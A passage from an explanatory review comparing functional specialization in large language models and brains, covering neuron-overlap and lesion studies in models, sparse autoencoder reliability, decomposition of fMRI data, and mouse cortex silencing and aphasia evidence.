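An index of 12.9% therefore means 229 shared neurons out of 1,000, and 3.0% means 58. Two random lists would share about one neuron, for an index of 0.05%. Tasks from different domains therefore share few neurons, but still about 60 times as many as expected by chance. Exceeding chance is easy, though, because some neurons probably influence almost any answer.

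The replacement experiments showed a sharper contrast. The researchers took the top neurons for one task and had the model work on a second task. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity they would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

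| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

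Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so about two thirds of the same-domain pairs come from it. Many of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, losses inside and outside the domain did not differ significantly, so the evidence for a separate social part is much weaker than for the others.

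Replacing activity in this way is also a harsh test, because it gives the model information that points to the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activity. Accuracy in the neurons' own domain then fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning and 6.2 for language, but by less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by about 0.6 points each time. The pattern held, but the model could evidently do most of its physical and social reasoning without the highest-scoring neurons.

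### A specialized core and a shared remainder

The top 0.1% is a very small part of a model, so Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cutoffs. Converted to shared neurons per 1,000, their results look like this:

| Neurons kept per task | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 227 | 47 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 229 | 58 | 1 |
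| Top 1% | 179 | 90 | 10 |
| Top 5% | 247 | 185 | 50 |

With the widest cutoff, tasks from different domains share nearly as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only 50 of the 185 shared neurons. The models look strongly modular if one counts only the most influential neurons, but only mildly modular if one includes the next few percent.

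The less influential neurons also contribute to performance. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The difference is clear, but these neurons still affect unrelated tasks too much to fit well with a definition that requires a module to have little effect on other tasks.

### Is it reasoning or wording?

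Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the overlap might reflect topics instead of ways of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while groups based on the best of four measures of meaning scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similar meaning, though the relationship was weakest when they used that best measure.

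As a second control, they ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that handles the grammar tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the problems.

The second control is less convincing than the first. GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in much more than reasoning. It also tended to give the same answer to both prompts in a pair. If the detail that distinguishes the prompts barely affects the answer, attribution scores will be mostly noise, and GPT-2 would show no structure regardless of what causes it in the larger models. Testing a large model on problems it understands but gets wrong would be a better comparison.

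Neither control rules out the possibility that some of the shared neurons may simply help to produce a certain kind of word. The researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, where a model prepares its next word. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, several social tasks end in an emotion, and the grammar tasks end in one of two word forms. One could check by asking for the result of a sum as a color ("red if the total is over 100, blue if not") and seeing whether the same neurons still matter.

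The link to the brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has recorded brain responses to many of the 46 tasks, and that they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. The grouping by shared neurons supports the four categories as a description of the models. Brain scans could test whether judging norms and guessing someone's goals activate the same tissue in people, and the models provide predictions for those tests.

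### Less tidy results from other methods

Earlier researchers had trouble finding such orderly specialization. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, tested language models with the method Fedorenko's group uses to locate the language network in people. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and marked the 1% of units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. Like the human language network, these units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. Switching off just 0.125% of a model's units, chosen the same way, badly hurt its performance on language tests, while switching off as many random units had little effect. With the full 1% switched off, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool".

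The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialized for demanding tasks by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. They found units specialized for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and units specialized for social reasoning in four.

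But a follow-up with 16 models, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found that switching off the selected units did no more harm than switching off random units or the least active ones. Switching off the units selected by the arithmetic localizer even impaired social reasoning more than switching off those selected by the social localizer.

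Hanna and colleagues offer an explanation that could also undermine the language result. A few units in language models have activity up to 20 times larger than that of others in the same layer, so a method that ranks units by differences in activity is likely to select them. Setting these units to zero can ruin a model's output, whatever their function. That would explain why zeroing the language units damages the output, but not why those units respond less to equations and code.

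Localizers also find different language units from those Han and colleagues found. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand any question put to it in words, so their method can't separate language from reasoning. When Han and colleagues removed the top language neurons, scores in other domains fell by less than half a point. The likely reason is that "The keys" and "The key" need the same basic processing, so the neurons involved have similar activity for both and drop out of the comparison. The remaining neurons are for choosing between grammatical forms, a much narrower function than the human language network's.

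Grammar may nevertheless be a real unit within models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), whose authors include two members of Han's team, reports that models use the same units for different kinds of agreement. There is similar evidence for social reasoning. In people, understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words draws on the network for thinking about other minds, and *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models also integrate these two abilities. Both papers rely on localizers, so the doubts about that method apply to them.

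Hanna and colleagues looked for complete circuits instead. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that can do a task when everything outside it receives activity from the wrong version of the prompt. They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five that need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming capitals. To judge a circuit, they measured

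F = (circuit's score − score on wrong prompts) / (full model's score − score on wrong prompts).

If the full model favors the right verb by 0.8, the wrong prompts lower that score to −0.6, and the circuit scores 0.59, then F is (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until F reached 0.85.

The resulting circuits overlapped little, even for tasks of the same kind. The typical Jaccard index was 0.15 for two tasks about form, 0.11 for two tasks about reasoning or knowledge, and 0.11 for one of each. This looks more like a separate mechanism for every task than a single part for language. But the two kinds of task did separate when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one form task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another form task, while circuits recovered only 1% to 5% on tasks of the other kind. The two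 groups separated more clearly when the researchers built circuits from neurons or larger components instead of connections.

The two teams counted different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the strong modularity Han and colleagues found. A circuit has to include nearly everything a task needs, while the top 0.1% includes only the most influential neurons. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of a model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that contain the neurons Han and colleagues studied. That fits a small specialized core surrounded by shared components, which the wider cutoffs also suggest. Model size and the choice of tasks could also matter, since three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun.

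### Interference or energy

Han and colleagues argue that specialization doesn't require pressure to save energy, since nothing in a language model's training penalizes active neurons. They propose instead that specialization reduces interference between skills. Predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic, an understanding of motives and some idea of how bullets travel, all at once. If the same neurons handled everything, the signals could get mixed up, and improving one skill during training might damage another.

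A simple formula describes interference during learning. Let *g*ₐ list how the error on task A changes with each weight, and let *g*ᵦ do the same for task B. A small training step of size η that reduces the error on B changes the error on A by about −η(*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

| *g*ₐ | *g*ᵦ | *g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ | Effect on A of learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
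| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | None |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | A improves |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | A gets worse |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | None |

The tasks in the first row depend on different weights, so they can't interfere with each other. The next two rows show that sharing weights may help or hurt. Related tasks should help each other more often, so one would expect a trained network to share neurons between two kinds of arithmetic but not between arithmetic and emotions, which is roughly what Han and colleagues found.

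The last row is a problem for this explanation because both tasks depend on both weights, yet neither disturbs the other. Interference is therefore a reason to use separate patterns, but those patterns could still share the same neurons. Something else must favor separate neurons. It may be that each neuron in these models applies a nonlinear step to its total input, so two computations that use it at the same time distort each other.

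Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. One could test it by training two models on the same material, with the kinds of reasoning mixed within each passage for one model and kept in separate passages for the other. If interference between signals during processing is the main problem, the first model's parts should become more separate than the second's.

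There are other possible explanations for modules besides interference and energy. In simulations that Salatiello reviews, modules arose when the environment kept changing, especially when new goals reused old subgoals. They also arose in constant environments when connections were penalized. Developers usually train language models with a small penalty of this kind, called weight decay, which discourages large weights. A bias toward short connections produced modular networks that still had brain-like mixed selectivity, so modules and generalist neurons can occur together.

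Language models therefore show that specialization doesn't require neurons that use a lot of energy. Energy may still matter in the brain, where saving energy and avoiding interference could both favor specialization.

### From models back to brains

Han and colleagues compare the match between models and brains to the evolution of wings in both birds and bats, which suggests that wings are a good solution to a common problem. Birds and bats evolved wings independently, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of the match could come from the text. The face and object networks are better evidence of independent convergence because they learned from photographs, but they cover far fewer abilities.

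The models also match the brain less closely than they appear to on formal reasoning. In people, these tasks engage the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active for almost anything difficult. The corresponding neurons in the models are much more specialized, since losing them lowered scores in other domains by only 3 points. If the models mirrored the brain, damage to these neurons should also have hurt performance on the harder social and physical problems.

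The models also differ from brains in where their specialized neurons sit. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and nothing in an ordinary language model's training favors placing related neurons side by side. If a brain were arranged this way, every voxel could contain all four kinds of neuron, and fMRI would show one general-purpose region. But fMRI shows distinct networks in human brains, so something must also bring similar neurons together. The obvious candidate is a pressure to keep wiring short. AlKhamissi's later model, Topo-Omni, formed clusters only when its training rewarded nearby units for responding alike.

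## Whether these methods would miss a module or invent one

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods identify the brain's parts correctly, because nobody knows for certain what those parts are. But they can test the same methods on machines and artificial networks whose parts they know. In such tests, the methods have both missed real parts and reported specialized parts that don't exist.

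### Lesions in a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simple processor that ran early Atari games. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a computer to simulate all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) as the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It has registers that hold numbers, a unit for arithmetic, and a decoder that turns each instruction into signals for the other parts, but it has no part devoted to a particular game.

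Jonas and Kording imitated brain lesions by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that each stopped all three games when jammed, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped exactly one. Jamming any of the others made no difference.

Those 186 transistors only carry out small general operations, such as a step in adding two numbers. They look specialized because one game can't start without them and the other two can. A transistor will seem specific to Donkey Kong if Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs its operation while starting up. With a fourth game, some of the 186 would probably matter for two games.

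Recordings were also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they have no direct role in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording think the rates probably differed between stages of the game.

They then decomposed the activity of all the transistors with non-negative matrix factorization, the method that produced the food component. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most readable results. Some components matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real signals, but they explain very little about how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording don't describe any component that matched the registers or the arithmetic unit.

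Finally, they averaged activity over small areas of the chip, much as a scanner does with tissue, and tested whether past activity in one area helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they inferred communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. They had placed these areas over known circuits, an advantage that researchers don't have with a brain.

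*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design computers in isolated layers, so someone designing transistors needn't think about games. But development and learning adjust the whole brain gradually, which may lead individual neurons to track things that matter to the animal. For instance, neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Language models also learn gradually, and researchers using similar methods have found many understandable parts in them.

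This is a good reason to expect the methods to find more in a brain than in a chip, and Jonas and Kording themselves say a mammal's brain is far more specialized than their processor. But the objection doesn't account for the 186 false specialists. The lesion test picked out "Donkey Kong transistors" in a machine that has none, so a similar result in a brain needs further support. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, because researchers could then see what that operation requires.

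In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as a better testing ground because their units combine weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Several studies of such networks have already found that how sharply single units are tuned matters much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and that very sharp tuning sometimes goes with worse performance.

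### Wired as modules without specializing

Béna and Goodman used small networks to test whether wiring reveals function. They built two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits, and which one depended on whether the two were both odd, both even or one of each. The obvious way to divide the work is for each group to recognize its own digit and signal to the other group only whether that digit is odd.

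They measured specialization by training a separate network to read the digits from each group's activity, disabling one group to see what was lost, and checking how much a group's activity changed when one digit stayed the same and the other varied. By all three measures, the groups specialized strongly only when there were almost no connections between them.

Simple arithmetic shows why Q, the usual score for modular wiring, did not reveal this. Each group could have 25 × 25 = 625 connections to the other. A Q of 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5, still allows about 69 connections in each direction to carry a one-word message, "odd" or "even". With a single connection each way, Q is 0.498, so the range from 69 connections to one covers only the top fifth of the scale.

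Specialization also depended on conditions that a wiring diagram wouldn't show. It increased when neither group had enough neurons to recognize both digits, and decreased when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then helped to predict the other. Someone with only the wiring diagram could easily report two functional modules that didn't exist. The maps of resting brain activity that suggest 11 modules, or chains of small patches, could contain the same error.

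The three measures could also miss specialization. When each group had its own output, one group often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is a division of labor, but their measures did not detect it because they tested for a preference for one digit. A search for brain regions that prefer certain categories could likewise miss a region specialized for an operation. But these are toy networks with one simple task, so they can't show how often either mistake happens with real brains.

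### Two voxels, three answers

Decomposition has a more basic problem, which is that different populations of neurons can produce exactly the same measurements. In the earlier example, a mixture of food neurons, (10, 0), and generalists, (5, 5), accounted exactly for voxels that read (6, 4) and (8, 2), where the first number is for food and the second for other things. A mixture of food neurons and neurons that respond to everything except food, (0, 10), accounts for them just as well:

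(6, 4) = 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10)

(8, 2) = 0.8 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10)

Alternatively, every neuron may have the same mild preference as its voxel. All three explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply very different degrees of specialization.

| Kinds of neuron | Specialists in voxel (6, 4) | Specialists in voxel (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Food only, and generalist | 20% | 60% |
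| Food only, and everything but food | 100% | 100% |
| Mild preferences of (6, 4) and (8, 2) | 0% | 0% |

Scanning these voxels again with less noise would not show which of the three explanations is right, since all three already fit the data exactly. Using thousands of pictures might not help either. The generalist pattern (5, 5) is half of (10, 0) plus half of (0, 10). As long as generalists respond to everything that food neurons respond to, an analyst can attribute some of the generalists' response to the food component without making any number negative.

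Mathematicians have found conditions under which non-negative matrix factorization has only one answer. One is that each component has a voxel that contains only that component and a picture that activates only that component. Researchers who separate materials in images have long relied on the voxel half of this condition, which they call the pure-pixel assumption, according to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025). *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets don't meet the full condition, and *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) explains that real data often don't meet a weaker one either.

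The condition fails if there are generalist neurons, because every picture of food activates them too, so no picture activates the food neurons alone. The method is therefore unreliable for determining whether the neurons in a voxel are specialists or generalists, which is the question neuroscientists disagree about.

The result then depends on the assumptions built into the method. A version that favors patterns with many zeros would return "food only" and "everything but food", while one that keeps the patterns as close together as the data allow would return the two mild preferences and no specialists. Van Dyck and colleagues consider it an advantage that banning negative numbers encourages sparse components that resemble parts, but the same tendency could make tissue look more specialized than it is.

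*Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* explains the different assumption behind the search that found a music component. Mixing independent quantities usually brings their distribution closer to a bell curve, so the algorithm looks for components whose contributions across voxels are as far from a bell curve as possible. This can work well, but it can't separate two populations if the density of each has a bell-shaped distribution across the cortex.

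A wider range of voxels can make one explanation more plausible. Suppose thousands of voxels fell between (10, 0) and (5, 5), and none responded more to other things than to food. Generalists would then be a better explanation than neurons for "everything but food", because those neurons ought to outnumber the food neurons in some voxels. Repeating the analysis in more people is less useful, because the same assumption will tend to lead to the same answer each time. Electrode recordings, such as those that supported the music component, are a better check.

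### Readable components in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also depend on assumptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, so that the networks had learned nothing, and trained SAEs on the resulting activity. Another language model wrote a description of each SAE component, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text were the ones that had activated the component. In many cases the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They did little better than chance when the researchers gave the network fresh random noise in place of each word, so high scores on this test are not automatic.

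A random network can produce readable components because it still passes on information about its input. A rare word, for example, still produces a distinctive pattern of activity after passing through random weights. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may correctly describe the little that such a network does. They also found a difference that the scores missed. In trained networks, components in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

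Brain studies could use the same kind of control. In *BrainExplore*, SAEs trained on measured brain responses matched an average of 104 concepts per person. The control would train SAEs on an untrained network's responses to the same photographs, with scanner-like noise added. If those SAEs matched 90 concepts, most of the brain's matches might reflect only what the photographs contain. A count near zero would make it much more likely that the matches reflect how the brain processes the photographs.

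SAEs can also miss most of the patterns in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from 3,200 known patterns in 100 dimensions, with about 20 patterns active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. This suggests that an SAE trained on brain scans could reproduce the data well but miss a population of neurons that responds to something rarely shown in the photographs.

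The fourth type, TopK, allows only a fixed number of components to be active at once. It recovered 99.9% of the patterns when all were equally common, so the failure is not inevitable. But on a real language model, SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues had partly fixed at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the model represents. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's real parts.

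### When two runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activity from the same model, with different random starting values. In one language model, Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the components in one SAE had a close match in the other. In a much smaller model the figure was 42%, and even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the components in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched components had good descriptions, so a real part may not turn up every time.

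Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that SAEs can be much more consistent. They reported an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which is different from the share of components that match. If 60% of pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 cutoff that Paulo and Belrose used. The two teams do disagree about TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than an older type.

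Later research suggests that the unstable components matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a component reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but one group nearly always reappeared and a smaller group almost never did. Removing unstable components did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

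The unstable components also occupied much the same region of activity in every run, even though the SAEs divided that region differently. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field, one using axes that run north and east and the other using axes that run northeast and northwest. In such cases a decomposition may correctly detect a structure but divide it into an arbitrary number of parts.

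The best evidence for real, stable parts comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They proved that if a network's activity is always exactly the sum of a few features, and the features occur in every combination, there is essentially one efficient list of features. No other list can describe every input using fewer features for each, and any smaller list must sometimes use at least twice as many. Their theory also predicts that small SAEs find the most common features and that larger ones keep those and add rarer ones. In two models that represent texts as lists of numbers, about 70% of the components in SAEs with roughly 4,000 components had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 components.

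This is good evidence against the view that SAE components are mostly accidents of training. Larger SAEs did sometimes split a broad component into narrower ones, as critics had observed, but in some cases the broad component returned in even larger SAEs. However, the condition that features occur in every combination will be hard to meet with brain scans because, for example, surfers rarely appear in photographs without waves.

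The amount of data is another concern. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer samples of a language model's activity with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million samples preserved the model's predictions nearly as well, but only 2% of its components closely matched those of the largest-sample SAE. With 50 million samples, 29% did. Brain researchers have about 10,000 photographs per person. They also train much smaller SAEs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an SAE that reconstructs brain scans well may still not have found reproducible parts.

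It is still unclear whether these methods would miss a module or invent one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's components reappear when it is retrained from different starting values, though broader groups of related components may be more consistent. It recommends that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error, which would be just as useful in brain studies.

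### A test with artificial voxels

The tests so far don't show how accurately scanning detects specialization that is known to exist. Researchers could find out by starting with a network whose specialized parts they have confirmed by removing them, such as the network that developed separate systems for faces and objects. They would average the activity of its neurons into artificial voxels, add noise, and run localizers and decompositions on the result. They could then measure how much of the known specialization these methods missed and how much false specialization they produced.

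Others have carried out parts of this test. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) describes how averaging neurons that prefer opposite orientations could make two pictures look almost identical in a scan, even if the neurons respond to them very differently. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) averaged nearby units of a vision network into artificial voxels and added noise, but did so to check statistical methods for comparing representations. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) mapped a network's responses to tasks as an fMRI experiment would. No published study seems to have combined these steps to measure how much specialization is lost or created.

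How the neurons are arranged would matter a great deal. Suppose a fifth of the neurons respond only to faces and are scattered at random. The share of face neurons across voxels of *n* neurons then has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*).

| Neurons per voxel | Share of face neurons in about 95% of voxels |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% to 28% |
| 10,000 | 19.2% to 20.8% |
| 100,000 | 19.7% to 20.3% |

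Real voxels are closest to the last row. Decomposition needs the mixture to vary from voxel to voxel, and a scanner would be very unlikely to detect differences this small. Decomposition would therefore miss these specialists even though they make up a fifth of the tissue. The calculation also suggests that if food neurons produce the food component, they must be at least loosely clustered. The test should therefore include random, clustered and smoothly varying layouts.

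It would also need networks without specialized neurons. One could take the same network, rotate its activity so that every neuron carries a little of every signal, and have the next layer undo the rotation. The network would give the same answers, but its face system would now be a pattern spread over many neurons. A decomposition could correctly identify this pattern, but that would not be evidence of face neurons. If the two versions looked alike after averaging, researchers could not use fMRI to distinguish dedicated neurons from shared ones. An untrained network would be a further control, since anything found there could not be the result of learning.

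Lindsay warns that researchers who know the right answer may be guided by it without realizing. The analysts should therefore not know which network their data came from.

Knowing these methods' error rates would help researchers interpret real scans. Suppose a method reports dedicated face neurons in nine out of ten networks that have them, but also in six out of ten that don't. If someone starts at 50% confidence that a brain has dedicated face neurons, the same report from a scan should raise that to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the method gave a false report for only one in ten networks without such neurons, the probability would rise to 90%.

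## Whether active regions are also necessary ones

Even an error-free scan would show only where a signal appears, and the brain may not need the signal in all of those places. Angelaki and colleagues, who found movement signals in most of the mouse brain, point out that silencing regions with strong task signals has sometimes had little effect on an animal's behavior. If a function depends on only a few of the active regions, recordings make it look more spread out than it is.

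Silencing regions one at a time can mislead as well. Suppose either of two regions can supply a signal that a mouse needs. The mouse is right 92% of the time with both regions, 90% with either one alone, and 50% with neither, which is chance level. An experimenter who silences each region in turn will see a drop of two points each time and probably conclude that neither region matters.

### Silencing the mouse cortex patch by patch

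Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, compared where signals appear with where they are needed. In their version of the wheel task, striped patterns could appear on both sides at once, and the mice had to center the one with higher contrast, or hold still if there was no pattern. They recorded activity over the upper surface of the cortex. They also silenced 52 sites, one at a time, by shining a laser through the skull at inhibitory neurons they had made light-sensitive.

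| Area | Neurons that followed the pattern | Neurons that followed an upcoming movement | Effect of silencing one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 25.2% | 2.8% | Choices shifted by 35 points |
| Frontal (secondary motor) | 5.6% | 12.0% | Choices shifted by 22 points |
| Primary motor | Few or none | 15.3% | Wheel turns about 21% slower |
| Primary touch | Few or none | 20.1% | None detected |

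The touch area had the largest share of neurons that tracked an upcoming movement, yet mice responded just as often when the researchers silenced it. Silencing a visual or frontal site made the mice behave as if they had not seen the pattern on the opposite side. Across the cortex, the size of this shift closely matched how well a site's activity revealed the pattern. How well a site's activity predicted movement did not predict the effect of silencing it.

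Brief laser pulses to the visual cortex stopped having an effect about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and pulses to the frontal area stopped having one at about 174 milliseconds. These times were also close to when each area carried the most information about the pattern. Zatka-Haas and colleagues then fitted a model of the mice's choices using only the recordings. It predicted that silencing the visual cortex would make mice turn the wheel the wrong way more often and that silencing the frontal area would not, and a further experiment gave similar results. Recordings from the same animals can therefore be a good guide to which areas are necessary for one variable and a bad guide for another.

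This is good evidence that most of the movement signals in the cortex are unnecessary for this task, at least when only one patch is silenced at a time. But the researchers silenced only one side of the brain in each trial, so the other side might have compensated. They also acknowledge that movement could depend on a signal spread so widely that no single patch matters. Very few cortical neurons predicted which way a mouse would turn, so the researchers suspect that the choice happens below the cortex, where they did not silence anything.

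### When the task gets harder

In *Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions*, Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019) tested 29 pairs of matching patches of cortex, silencing the left and right patches of a pair at once while mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. In the easiest version, a tall marker showed which arm held the reward. In another, the marker disappeared for the last meter, so the mice had to remember it. In the hardest, towers appeared briefly on both sides along the way, and the reward was on the side with more towers.

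| Task | Correct without the laser | Patches whose silencing lowered performance |
|---|---|---|
| Marker always visible | 92.7% | Visual areas and, to a lesser extent, a frontal area |
| Marker disappears | 73.2% | All 29 |
| Count the towers | 69.3% | All 29 |

In the easy task, few patches mattered even when Pinto and colleagues silenced both sides, so compensation by the other hemisphere is less likely to explain the earlier result. But the other two tasks show that which regions are necessary depends on the task. A laboratory that had tested only the easy maze would have concluded that most of this cortex was unnecessary for finding the reward.

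Pinto and colleagues also report that silencing did more harm the harder the task was. Some of this could come from measuring harm as a share of what the mice achieved above guessing. By that measure, a 9.3-point drop counts as a 22% loss in the easy maze but a 48% loss in the tower maze. The finding that all 29 patches mattered does not depend on this choice of measure.

The patches evidently contribute different things, because the effect of silencing depended on which patch was silenced. In the tower task, silencing frontal patches made mice strongly favor one side, while silencing patches further back did so much less. In the memory task, silencing patches nearer the back and the midline produced the largest bias. These differences count against an explanation in the spirit of Lashley's, that a hard task needs more cortex, no matter which part. If that were right, silencing any patch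 should have caused much the same problem.

The count of 29 is probably still too high. The laser suppressed tissue up to 1.5 to 2 mm away, which covers several areas in a mouse, though weaker light also had widespread effects. Disturbing almost any area may also impair a hard task, even if the task doesn't need that area.

### People who lose language and keep reasoning

People with severe aphasia, the loss of language after damage to the left hemisphere, provide a natural test of whether other kinds of thought need the language areas.

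Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large left-hemisphere lesions. The men understood the words "lion", "hunted" and "man" but could not tell "the lion hunted the man" from "the man hunted the lion". They could tell 52 − 11 from 11 − 52, where order matters in the same way. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a patient, PH, who had lost much of his grammar but performed almost perfectly on tests of whether he understood that someone else held a mistaken belief. He also passed a nonverbal test of whether he understood what one person thinks another believes.

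*Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) combines brain scans with tests of people with brain damage. Two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., understood sentences no better than chance. They scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of working out which shape completes a pattern. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, they could also explain the rules by gesturing or sketching. In scans of healthy people, the language areas responded little or not at all to three kinds of reasoning. The regions that were largely inactive in the scans were also unnecessary for solving the patterns, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

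Many people with aphasia also have trouble with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) notes that earlier studies consistently linked the most severe aphasia with the most severe number problems. This link doesn't establish that arithmetic depends on language, because a stroke large enough to destroy language will often damage neighboring tissue too. The two problems can therefore occur together even if they depend on different areas. A single person who has lost one ability and kept the other is stronger evidence that the two are separate. But the three men in the arithmetic study were all university graduates, and one had been a professor of mathematics, so their arithmetic may have been unusually robust. Their cases also don't show whether a child could learn arithmetic without language.

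### Faces lost, spared and distorted

A patient who loses one ability and keeps another may just have lost the more demanding one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though walking also uses the knee. Neurologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task 1 and manages task 2, and another does the reverse. When the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955, he also required the two patients to have damage in different places. Later researchers often dropped this condition, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

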